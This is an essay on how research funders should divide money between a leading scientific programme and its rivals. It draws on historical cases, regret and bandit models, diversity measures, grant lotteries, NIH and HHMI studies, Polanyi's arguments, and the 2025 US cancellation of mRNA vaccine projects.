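In the third case, Lakatos actively encouraged his student Peter Urbach, who judged in 1974 that the environmental account of differences in average IQ between groups was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores in 14 countries had risen steeply between generations. Young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years. The later generations were the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones, so genes could not explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode an "own goal" for Lakatos's methodology. Flynn's result doesn't by itself explain any other gap between groups, but it shows that the environment can produce very large gaps, which critics of the environmental account had doubted.

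Funders who followed the standard would have cut all three programmes, so Feyerabend was right that it can't safely be used to decide when to end a programme. But those funders may have lost little, because the evidence that revived each programme came mostly from people who had no interest in reviving it. Navies paid for much of the work on the sea floor, and the magnetometers were developed from wartime equipment for hunting submarines. Hinton's students trained their network on graphics chips designed for video games, using labelled photographs that other researchers had collected. The Dutch scores came from routine tests of military conscripts. Spending ten times as much on continental drift in 1930 would probably not have produced the decisive evidence much sooner.

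Each programme did need a few people who knew the old arguments and could see what the new evidence meant. Keeping them was cheap. CIFAR's grants are one example. Another is the Carnegie Institution of Washington's funding of Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, to go to South America in 1923 and compare its rocks with those of southern Africa. He became one of Wegener's most important supporters, and his comparisons sustained the case for drift through the decades when few geologists would consider it.

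These cases are famous because the programmes recovered, and most abandoned programmes don't. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and within a year or so most scientists had given up on the idea. Google spent around $10 million between 2015 and 2019 on a new investigation by about 30 researchers. They found no sign of cold fusion, though they developed some useful instruments and techniques. A funder who re-examines abandoned programmes should expect most of these attempts to end similarly.

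## How much to keep for alternatives when probabilities cannot be trusted

Kitcher's funder had to know the return functions, and the funder in the breakthrough model had to know how often a sound programme succeeds. Estimates of both are least reliable for the programmes a reserve should support, because hardly anyone has worked on them. A funder can still choose a sensible reserve by using methods that don't rely on exact probabilities.

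### Predicting what research will find

According to Shaw, Kitcher's and Strevens's models both assume that people can predict the content of future research reasonably well. He calls this assumption the "projection postulate". Strevens concedes that if nobody knows the programmes' real potential, "optimality may be out of reach". Shaw borrows two arguments against the postulate from Feyerabend.

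A funder may expect programme A to achieve more than programme B over the next five years, but B might still achieve more over fifty, and nobody can forecast that far. Feyerabend thought that scientists usually drop theories "long before they have had an opportunity to show their virtues". Shaw concludes that a short-term forecast justifies favouring A only when the results are urgent. That seems too strong. If the funder knows nothing about either programme's distant future, the five-year forecast is the only known difference between them, and it favours A. But B's possible later success is a good reason not to give A all the funding, since B has to survive to achieve anything later.

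The other argument is that any check of the forecasts is circular. To find out whether experts underrate unfashionable programmes, a funder would have to see how those programmes do with proper support, which they don't get because experts rate them low. As Feyerabend put it, "prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis". Shaw also cites an analysis of 32,546 applications to the NIH, in which novelty contributed only 1.4 points to a project's score and significance contributed 6.7.

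Shaw thinks Feyerabend overlooked an exception. Researchers in an established programme can often make good forecasts, because they share methods and know roughly which problems they can solve. A funder may therefore be able to predict what the leading programme would do with another million dollars, but have little idea what a rival would do with it.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a further difficulty, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists came to believe, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time just as well as the accepted ones. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by particles that the parents' organs shed into their reproductive cells. He seems not to have considered that parent and child might resemble each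 other because both grew from the same inherited material. Some critics replied that today's larger scientific community searches for alternatives more thoroughly. Stanford answered in 2015 that professional training, peer review and very large projects have made scientists more conservative.

If Stanford is right, the probabilities of all the known programmes in a field may add up to much less than 1. A reserve that supports only the existing rivals then doesn't cover the possibility that every known programme is wrong. Some of the reserve should go to people who are looking for new theories and have no programme yet.

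Track records still have some use. In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) compared the work of about 4,400 researchers in two consecutive five-year periods. Those who ranked high in the first period tended to rank high in the second. The number of papers they published was the most stable measure, and average citations per paper varied much more.

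Reviewers know something too. They can hardly rank the strong proposals, but *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, cites evidence that review scores do pick out the best 2% at the NIH. These findings are about people and proposals, not programmes, and a researcher can publish steadily for decades in a programme that turns out to be wrong. The findings therefore support rough judgements, such as "the leading programme is probably right", better than precise ones.

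### Choosing by regret

A funder can decide without probabilities by minimising its largest possible regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between what the funder achieved and what the best choice would have achieved.

Suppose that exactly one of two programmes is right and that the payoff is 100 times the square root of that programme's share of the money. If the right programme gets all the money, the payoff is 100. If it gets 10%, the payoff is 100 × √0.1, or about 32, so the regret is about 68.

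| Leader's share | Rival's share | Regret if the leader is right | Regret if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 68 |
| 80% | 20% | 11 | 55 |
| 50% | 50% | 29 | 29 |

The even split has the least bad worst case. But the first 10% held in reserve offers the best trade-off in the table, because it loses 5 points if the leader is right and saves 32 if the rival is.

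Minimising the worst regret has two serious drawbacks. It ignores the evidence, so the funder would still divide the money equally after the leading programme had confirmed three predictions. It also depends on how the funder counts programmes. With ten on the list, each gets 10%, but a group of theorists could raise their share to about 18% by splitting their programme into two with different names.

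Suppose a funder trusts the evidence only enough to say that the leading programme has at least a 0.6 chance of being right. For any split that favours the leader, the worst case is a chance of exactly 0.6, so a cautious funder should use that figure. If returns grow with the square root of funding, the best ratio between the two shares is the square of the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25, which gives the leader 69% and the alternative 31%.

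| Lowest chance the funder can justify for the leader | Leader's share | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 1% |

The reserve shrinks quickly as confidence rises, so overconfidence could substantially reduce the payoff. Suppose a funder believes the chance is 0.9 but keeps 10% in reserve instead of the smaller amount that belief implies. If the belief is correct, the extra caution lowers the expected payoff by about 2 points, from 90.6 to 88.5. If the chance is really 0.6, it raises the expected payoff by more than 5 points, from 64.1 to 69.6.

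These figures assume a single rival. If two rivals shared the remaining 0.4 probability equally, the best total reserve would fall from 31% to 18%, because splitting the money between them gives less protection against either one.

### When a small reserve buys nothing

With square-root returns, the first dollars are the most productive, but a programme that needs a critical mass achieves nothing with its first dollars. Suppose neither programme can achieve anything with less than 20% of the money, and that payoffs are otherwise as before. A 90/10 split now has a regret of 5 if the leader is right and 100 if the rival is. Giving the leader everything lowers the first regret to 0 and leaves the second at 100. A 10% reserve is therefore worse than none, and the funder should keep either nothing or at least 20% for the rival.

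If each programme needs 60% of the budget, the funder can support only one. Choosing by coin toss at least reduces the expected regret to 50 in either case.

Keeping a programme alive usually takes much less money than making a discovery with it, as the small grants that sustained research on neural networks and continental drift suggest. A 10% reserve may therefore be too small to produce results but large enough to keep a few experts at work until the funder has reason to spend more. A funder with that aim should judge the reserve by whether those experts are still working on the programme and still competent, because judging it by discoveries would lead the funder to cancel it.

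### Planning for the worst case

In the bandit problems described earlier, each programme's results followed some pattern that the funder could learn. Computer scientists also study adversarial bandits, in which an opponent who knows the funder's method may have set the results in advance. If that method is predictable, the opponent can work out which programme the funder will pick each year and make that programme fail. The funder therefore has to choose partly at random.

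The best-known method is Exp3, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 2002. With K options, the probability of choosing option i is

(1 − γ) × (weight of i ÷ sum of all weights) + γ/K

A programme's weight grows exponentially with its estimated successes. γ is the share of choices that the funder makes at random. With four programmes and γ at 0.2, each programme has at least a 5% chance of being chosen in every round, so even one that is far ahead has at most an 85% chance.

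Exp3 keeps every option's probability of selection above zero for two reasons. First, the funder sees results only from the option it tried, so it would never find out that an abandoned programme had improved. Second, Exp3 corrects for how rarely the funder tries each option by dividing the result by that option's probability, which is impossible if the probability is zero. If a programme with a 5% chance of selection succeeds when the funder tries it, Exp3 counts that as 20 successes, to make up for the 19 rounds in 20, on average, when the funder doesn't try it. Later versions drop the γ term, but their exponential weights still keep every probability above zero.

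Auer and his colleagues proved that, whatever the opponent does, a funder using Exp3 with a suitable γ will on average fall short of the best single option by at most about

2.6 × √(T × K × ln K)

Here T is the number of rounds, and each round yields between 0 and 1. With four programmes and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 195, or less than 0.2 per round. With four programmes and 20 annual rounds, the limit is about 28, which is more than the highest possible total yield of 20. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for this funder until 39 years have passed.

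The guarantee also compares the funder with the programme that does best over the whole period, but the funding rule is for fields where the best programme changes. The same paper gives a variant for that case, with a weaker guarantee. Both the comparison and the proof have limits, since the proof assumes that the funder's past choices don't affect how well a programme would do now, whereas a real programme loses its people when it isn't funded.

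Giving a programme a 5% chance of the whole budget each year is also different from giving it 5% of the budget every year. A programme funded only one year in twenty will have lost its staff long before the money arrives. A funder who can divide the money should usually pay for several programmes every year, which also lets it see results from all of them. For a research funder, Exp3 is more useful as a reason to keep funding every serious option than as a way to calculate the reserve.

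### Why ten similar projects are a poor reserve

A funder might keep 20% in reserve, spend it on ten projects and still have very little protection. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, distinguishes three parts of diversity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* defines variety as the number of types, balance as how evenly the elements are spread across them, and disparity as how much the types differ. Ten projects with equal budgets have high variety and perfect balance, but almost no disparity if they all rest on the same idea.

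Suppose ten projects can succeed only if a shared assumption is true. The assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is, each project has an independent 50% chance of success. Each project then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 20%, because they all fail if the assumption is false. Three unrelated projects with a 10% chance each would have a 27% chance of at least one success.

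Stirling combines the three parts in one measure. Its simplest form is the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the projects funded by two dollars drawn at random from the reserve. If the ten similar projects differ from each other by 0.05, the score is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. Two projects with equal budgets that differ by 0.8 score 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, almost nine times as much.

A single diversity score can hide what a portfolio lacks, because a funder can raise it by adding projects, evening out budgets or choosing more distant ideas. *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) shows how to measure each of these separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, before recombining them. For a reserve, disparity, or the distance between ideas, matters most but is the hardest to measure. String theory and loop quantum gravity look very different to the people working on them, yet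 both treat gravity as a quantum phenomenon, whereas Oppenheim's approach leaves spacetime classical. If gravity is not quantum, a reserve containing only theories of quantum gravity will fail along with the leading programme, however different their mathematics is.

Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot notice when the alternatives to a leading programme all depend on the same assumption being false. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, argue that funders should judge a research portfolio as a whole rather than as the sum of its parts. Funders can begin by writing down, for each alternative project, which assumption would have to be false for the leading programme to fail and the project to succeed. If the assumption is the same for every project, they have only one alternative.

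### Where the proposed percentages come from

Several people have recommended a figure for exploratory work, including the Harvard astrophysicist Abraham Loeb, who suggested that agencies set aside "say 20%" for research without specific goals. Loeb (2012) argues from examples in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*. In the early 1960s, a NASA panel rejected an X-ray telescope because it expected the telescope to detect little except ordinary stars. The first X-ray satellite, which flew about a decade later, revealed many black holes, exploded stars and clusters of galaxies. Loeb also cites Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, where researchers with unusual freedom invented the transistor and accidentally discovered the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

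These are good reasons to pay for some open-ended research, but they don't favour 20% over 10% or 30%. Loeb's examples are also all successes, and he doesn't count the open-ended projects that found nothing. The money would go to "centers of excellence", whose members might well choose to work on the leading programme. Loeb's earlier essay, *Taking "The Road Not Taken"* (2010), advised young astrophysicists to spend 50% of their time on safe topics, 30% on riskier ones and 20% on very risky ones. It gives no calculation to support this split either. Loeb estimated that most were spending only 5% of their time on very risky topics.

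Companies have chosen similar figures. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 3M began in 1948 to let its scientists and engineers spend 15% of their time on their own inventions, and that Google gave researchers one day a week for the same purpose, a policy that led to Gmail.

A simulation seems to offer firmer support for 15%. Balija and Sahoo (2026), in *Explore-Then-Commit with Intelligent Dynamic Expertise Amplification*, had simulated researchers try several directions for a while and then commit to the best one. They recommend 15% exploration as a guideline for any field, including medical research budgets. But in their own results for scientific discovery, 10% came first:

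| Share of time spent exploring | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.41 |
| 5% | 13.97 |
| 10% | 15.47 |
| 15% | 15.15 |
| 20% | 15.14 |
| 30% | 14.59 |
| 40% | 15.09 |

With only 100 simulated researchers per strategy, the difference in results between 10% and 15% exploration could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that some exploration is much better than none, and that the exact share matters little between 10% and 40%. Balija and Sahoo also report that the best share grows roughly with the square root of the number of directions divided by the length of the career. Four times as many directions would double the best share, so no single percentage could suit every field.

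More importantly, the researchers use their 15% to explore at the beginning and then commit completely, so it is not a reserve. The simulation also rewards commitment by design, since researchers become more productive as they build expertise in one direction. A funder therefore can't use the simulation to decide how much to keep for rivals while a leader is ahead.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados came to the opposite conclusion when they looked for the allocation that would have maximised researchers' later performance. The best share for exploration was zero, and the best version of their lottery funded only five of the 4,400 researchers. They explain this by saying that a few researchers produce most of the impact and are partly predictable. But they assumed that a researcher's contribution is proportional to the money received. Under that assumption, any useful forecast will favour extreme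 concentration, because the best researcher's millionth dollar produces as much as the first. If returns instead grew with the square root of the money, a researcher with a score of 0.9 should get about three times as much as one with 0.5, and everyone with a positive score should get something.

The popularity of 15% and 20% is therefore not much evidence for either figure. The figures refer to working hours, agency budgets and the early part of a career, and none comes from measuring what rival programmes do with extra money. In the example with square-root returns, a 20% reserve suits a funder who can say only that the leader has at least a two-in-three chance of being right. A funder defending a particular figure should state such a minimum probability and the smallest amount on which a rival can do useful work.

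### Lotteries

If reviewers can't rank the strong proposals, a funder can hold a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Shaw favours a version in which reviewers exclude only the cranks and everyone else has an equal chance.

A lottery makes it hard to sustain a line of work. If one application in five succeeds, the chance of winning three grants in a row is less than 1%. Shaw would therefore fund established programmes separately, through long-term grants or many smaller ones, and use the lottery for new ideas.

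The best-known theoretical case for lotteries comes from a simulation in Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. It represents a field as a landscape in which each square is a possible project and its height is the project's importance. Simulated scientists finish a project in two to seven years, then propose the best one next to it. They compete for money with newcomers, who start at random places. Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund over 50 simulated years.

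Simulated peer review picks the highest proposals, but only among those within two squares of past or present work, because reviewers can't judge anything less familiar. Avin based that distance on a study in which reviewers' scores dropped sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. The lottery ignores height. A third method, "triage", spends half the money on the highest of the familiar proposals and distributes the other half by lottery among the unfamiliar ones.

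On landscapes with at least 10,000 squares, the lottery and triage generally did better than peer review. When reviewers could see four or five squares, triage kept its lead. Avin also tested choosing projects with perfect knowledge of each one's current importance. This did best when a discovery used up only its own square. When discoveries also made similar projects less valuable and opened up new areas elsewhere, perfect knowledge did about as well as the lottery on large landscapes, because funding the projects that are most important now is not always the best way to reach the most important later ones.

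Avin acknowledges that the model favours exploration in some ways. In the model, discoveries reduce the value of nearby work and create new opportunities at random places, and experienced scientists are no better than beginners. Avin also warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. Still, the result suggests that a funder should worry more about reviewers' short-sightedness in a broad field than in a narrow one.

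Sorzano and Pueche-Granados propose a biased lottery as a compromise. A researcher with a past-performance score of s, between 0 and 1, has a chance of selection proportional to

exp[(1 − α) × s ÷ (α × τ)]

Both α and τ control how much the lottery explores. If α is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, a researcher with a score of 0.9 is about 7.4 times as likely to win as one with 0.5. Raising τ to 1 reduces that to about 1.5 times. As in Exp3, everyone has some chance. But the data can't determine how much to explore, and Sorzano and Pueche-Granados accept that funders must decide this as a matter of policy. Scoring people on past publications also favours programmes that already have money. Their study left out anyone with fewer than two papers in the first five-year period, which probably excluded many newcomers.

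Some funders already use partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to award grants for transformative ideas. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 63% of 126 applicants surveyed found a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tried funding the few proposals that all reviewers consider outstanding, then drawing lots among the other good ones. Lotteries save reviewers time, but pilot studies suggest that applicants spend as long as before on their proposals.

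The British Academy switched to a partial lottery in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...* that applications rose significantly, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were also winning grants, and that rejected applicants seemed to accept the outcome more readily.

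These are real benefits, but they concern who applies and who wins, not whether lotteries lead to better research. Lotteries do make that question easier to study, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the New Zealand scheme to compare short-listed researchers who did and didn't get money. They followed only 88 people, for an average of 3.8 years, so they could have detected only a large effect.

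In 2020 the philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objected that supporters of lotteries treat projects as if they were independent. Bedessem argued that a project's interest comes from its place in a web of concepts, instruments and techniques that researchers share, and that a random draw ignores those connections. Bedessem also criticised conventional peer review, and preferred to decentralise funding decisions. The objection to lotteries is strongest when they are used for whole programmes. Three projects that build on each other may be worth far more than three unrelated ones, and a lottery might fund the first and third but not the second.

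Lotteries also don't correct an imbalance between programmes in practice. They do in Avin's model because newcomers arrive at random places on the landscape, whereas real newcomers mostly work where there are already supervisors and jobs. Suppose 90 of 100 good proposals come from the leading programme and 10 from its rivals, and the funder can afford 20. A fair lottery gives the rivals two grants on average, and about one time in ten it gives them none. The rivals might have so few proposals because the funder neglected them in earlier years.

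The funder can fix this by deciding the shares first and drawing lots within each group. With a 20% reserve, it would fund 4 of the rivals' 10 proposals and 16 of the leader's 90. Rivals would then have a 40% chance of success, compared with about 18% for the leader's researchers, who would have a strong incentive to describe their work as an alternative. Even with a lottery, somebody has to check whether it really is one.

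## Who carries out the rule: panels, programme managers and independent funders

Most fields have several funders. The NIH is the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, but it provided only 27% of the funding in 2012, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025). Agencies, foundations and companies therefore divide a field's money between them, and may do so without consulting each other.

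### Several funders and one reserve

Suppose five agencies each have $20 million a year for a field with one leading programme and four rivals, and a rival needs $15 million a year to achieve anything. If every agency gives all its money to the leader, nobody holds a reserve. If each keeps back 10%, the five reserves add up to $10 million, too little for even one rival. If each keeps back 20%, the reserves can support one rival, but only if at least four agencies choose the same one. If each agency picks a rival at random, the chance of this is one in 16. Otherwise the field spends $20 million on rivals and none of them gets the $15 million it needs.

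The agencies would do better if one of them gave its whole budget to a single rival and the other four backed the leader. The field would still spend 80% of its money on the leader, but the rival would have enough to work with. It is hard to find an agency willing to do this, because it will have mostly failures to show the politicians who approve its budget. Even if agencies are willing, too few or too many may back a rival. If each of the five independently does so with a probability of one in five, nobody backs a rival 33% of the time, and two or more agencies do 26% of the time. Agencies can avoid this fairly easily by telling each other what they plan to fund.

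With a single central funder, a good idea has only one chance of being supported. If a promising new programme has a 30% chance of convincing any one funder, and five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 83%. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this kind of arrangement lets through more bad projects as well as more good ones. If each funder has a 10% chance of supporting a poor programme, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time. That risk is reasonable when a first grant is small. But if all five ask the same reviewers, their judgments are no longer independent, and the chance that a promising programme finds support falls back towards 30%.

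Funders could also divide the field between them, with one agency for each programme. Every programme would then have a funder, but the second part of the funding rule would be very hard to carry out, because money would have to move from one agency's budget to another's. Each agency would defend its own programme, much as small drug companies with only one drug do. It seems better for one agency to specialise in programmes that are not currently leading. When a rival overtakes the leader, that agency changes what it funds and keeps its budget.

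### How panels treat risk

An agency that holds the reserve still has to choose projects, and most public agencies leave this to panels of scientists. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) report a common complaint that the NIH avoids risk by asking for preliminary findings as evidence that a project is feasible. An applicant who has such findings has often already got past the riskiest part. Reviewers may also dislike risk itself. In the experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored mock proposals, and a proposal's risks predicted their scores better than its strengths did.

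Averaging the scores makes this worse. NIH reviewers score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A proposal scored 3, 3 and 3 averages 3.0, while one scored 1, 1 and 8 averages 3.3. An agency that goes by the average will fund the first, though two of the three reviewers gave the second the best possible score. Dropping each proposal's worst score would reverse the order.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for the effect in real decisions, using 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard grant, the R01, between 1980 and 2015. When an R01 ends, the researcher can compete to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers each grant produced to measure its risk in four ways. They then compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants with those for the safest tenth, adjusting for the researcher, the grant and the institution.

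| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Later work cites a paper but not the papers it built on | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Topics are new to the researcher | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topics differ from those of others funded through the same panel | 4.0 | 9.5% |

On the first measure, this is a drop from roughly 46% to 37%. Novel grants, however, were renewed more often than average. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that novelty and risk are different. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers, for example, was very novel but fairly simple to test.

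Azoulay and Greenblatt had data only on grants that the NIH had funded, and they excluded grants that produced no papers, so the complete failures are missing. They also infer the risk of the next stage from the outcome of the last one. Some researchers may not have applied for renewal. Someone who has moved to a new topic might prefer to apply for a new grant, and in these data that choice would look like a penalty for changing direction. Azoulay (2023) proposed using NIH application records to see whether the penalty also affects first grants, and testing peer review reforms in randomised trials.

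Some penalty is sensible, since a funder shouldn't renew every risky grant that failed. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the actual penalty is too large because it is greater for new investigators and tends to be greater for novel research. Panels know least about these grants, so they have the most to learn from them. Papers from renewed risky grants also received more citations in patents, as one would expect if panels hold risky work to a higher standard. But this compares averages, and whether panels should renew more risky grants depends on the quality of those they narrowly rejected, which nobody has measured.

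The NIH has separate awards for high-risk research. In 2021 it made 106 of them, worth 1.8% of its spending on R01-type grants. Even that overstates its reserve under the funding rule, because a very risky project can belong to the leading programme.

### Managers and funders of people

A programme manager who can overrule the reviewers doesn't need them to agree. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one was enthusiastic. Funding such a proposal puts less money at risk if the director can cancel the project later.

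Programme managers don't always use their freedom to fund work without a panel's approval. The US National Science Foundation used to let its programme officers spend up to 5% of their budgets on small exploratory grants without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander found in 2013 that the officers had spent well under 1%. A manager who backs a failure can't share the blame the way panel members can.

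Other funders select people and let them choose their own projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the best-known of these funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation. At the time, HHMI appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was forgiving at the first review. NIH grants were for specific projects, usually lasted three to five years, and were hard to renew without results.

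The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed over time. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by about 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved further from their earlier topics.

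The number of flops rose by about the same percentage as the total number of papers, so the proportion of flops hardly changed, while the proportion of top papers rose by about 40%. People usually describe this as more hits and more flops, which is true of the counts but not of the proportions. If these estimates are right, the scientists had more hits without a higher failure rate among their published papers. The figures don't include failed experiments that never became papers.

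The comparison can't show which part of HHMI's approach works. HHMI's scientists get generous budgets as well as freedom, and HHMI may be good at spotting people who are about to do something important. Weighting by past record would not correct for that. Funding people rather than projects also doesn't necessarily help rival programmes. HHMI mostly picks scientists who are already very successful, and many of them work in the leading programme of their field. A funder who lets people choose their own projects can't guarantee that any of them will choose a rival programme. CIFAR's small grants for neural networks did keep a rival programme going, but CIFAR chose people who were already committed to it.

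### Mavericks and followers

Johansson and Matsubara argue that science needs a mix of people who take risks, people who criticise and people who do routine work. In the same year, Weisberg and Muldoon published a simulation that seemed to support part of this argument.

Weisberg and Muldoon, like Avin later, represented a field as a landscape. Theirs had about 10,000 squares and two hills, and higher squares stood for approaches with more significant results. Scientists start on the low ground and can see only the squares next to them. In one version they ignore each other and climb whenever they can. In others they are "followers", who are drawn to squares that colleagues have visited, or "mavericks", who avoid those squares. Followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and mavericks did much better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more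 productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found a mistake in the code. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the program also let them move to one that was equally good. On the flat ground, where every square is worth nothing, they could go back and forth between visited squares and never find a hill, which made following look worse than it is.

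The reasoning was also mistaken. Mavericks did help followers, but replacing the followers with more mavericks helped even more. The simulation therefore gave no reason for a mixture unless mavericks cost more, and the model doesn't include costs. Alexander and his co-authors added that avoiding other people's approaches isn't always the best way to search, and that learning from others may not help much either in complicated landscapes, where similar approaches can have very different value.

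Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the problem to implausible assumptions and built a new model in which a mixture of explorers and extractors does help. Explorers find good areas by looking for approaches very different from everyone else's. Extractors then work through those areas by looking for approaches similar but not identical to existing ones. The mixture is better only if scientists can make fairly large changes of approach and know about work quite unlike their own.

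A funder can influence both conditions, for example by paying for scientists to retrain or to spend a year with a rival group. But the models are too abstract to show what proportion of explorers a funder should support. They also leave out Johansson and Matsubara's critics. Every simulated scientist who reaches a square sees its true height, so nobody needs to check anyone else's results. Real fields need such checks, like the one the British team made when it took its lasers to Moscow.

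### Should funders steer at all?

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, would have left the balance between concentrating and diversifying to the scientists. In 1951 he compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle that a team has to finish quickly. *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry* (Kaaronen, 2018) revives his argument. Polanyi thought the best method was to let as many helpers as could conveniently fit around the puzzle work on it together, each seeing what the others had just done and looking for the next piece. Nobody can plan the steps in advance, so a supervisor who gave everyone instructions would reduce the team to the speed of one person. Scientists adjust to each other's results in a similar way. They also judge work in neighbouring fields, which overlap with further fields, so common standards can spread through science with nobody in charge.

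Polanyi could see an example of the alternative in the Soviet Union. The state had put genetics under the control of Trofim Lysenko and his allies, who denied that genes exist and believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. It dismissed, imprisoned or executed thousands of scientists who disagreed, and Soviet geneticists had no independent funder to turn to.

The jigsaw analogy is a good argument against telling scientists which experiment to do next, but a poor guide to dividing money between rival programmes. The helpers doing the jigsaw can all see the whole table. In Muldoon and Weisberg's later model, simulated scientists who could see only a few colleagues crowded onto the easier project. The helpers also agree on the picture they are making, while people in rival programmes are trying to make different pictures from the same pieces. The helpers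 also have no careers to protect, whereas a physicist who could help the field by joining a neglected programme may reasonably decline because the move would hurt their job prospects.

Others have wanted much more direction. The physicist J. D. Bernal, whom Polanyi spent years opposing, argued in 1939 that society should plan science to meet its needs. Daniel Sarewitz's *Saving Science* (2016) argued that scientists left to themselves drift towards questions that matter mainly to other scientists, and that much of modern technology exists because the American military knew what it wanted and paid for it. The case for direction is most convincing when a funder has a practical goal and can tell whether it has been reached. It is much less convincing for quantum gravity, which has no comparable practical goal.

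A funder can accept most of Polanyi's argument and still keep a reserve. It can set aside 20% of a field's money for rivals of the leading programme without choosing anyone's experiments. Polanyi and Kaaronen object to outsiders overruling scientific opinion about what is true or worth doing, not to public money for science. A reserve can come close to overruling that opinion when it overwhelmingly favours the leading programme, so it helps if the funder sets only the reserve's size and researchers who understand the rivals choose the projects.

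### The mRNA decision

On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make part of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. The projects belonged to BARDA, the HHS agency that pays for defences against pandemics. BARDA would let a few contracts in their final stages finish but would start no new mRNA projects.

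The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer and broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and the department named whole-virus vaccines as one example. The announcement contains no figures to support the claims about effectiveness or safety.

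HHS had already launched a whole-virus programme, Generation Gold Standard, with the NIH on 1 May (HHS, 2025). Its researchers kill viruses with a chemical called beta-propiolactone and use the whole dead virus as the vaccine. They hope that one vaccine will protect against many strains of flu, a goal scientists have pursued for decades. CBS News reported that HHS had transferred $500 million to the programme (according to HealthDay) and that it had skipped the usual review by NIH and BARDA scientists (according to European Medical Journal's *US unveils new universal vaccine platform*).

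Scientists told Science News, in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*, that the department's claims about safety and efficacy were factually incorrect. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did become much worse at preventing infection as the virus changed, and in rare cases they can cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men. But they went on preventing severe illness, and ordinary flu vaccines also lose effectiveness as the virus mutates. Hong Kong provides a rough comparison with a whole-virus vaccine, because it used both Pfizer's mRNA vaccine and CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine made with beta-propiolactone. In early 2022, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine reduced severe illness and death among people aged 60 or over by about 89%, compared with 70% for CoronaVac. Three doses of either vaccine reduced them by about 98%. This favours mRNA, but not decisively, since the new American vaccines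 have a different design from CoronaVac.

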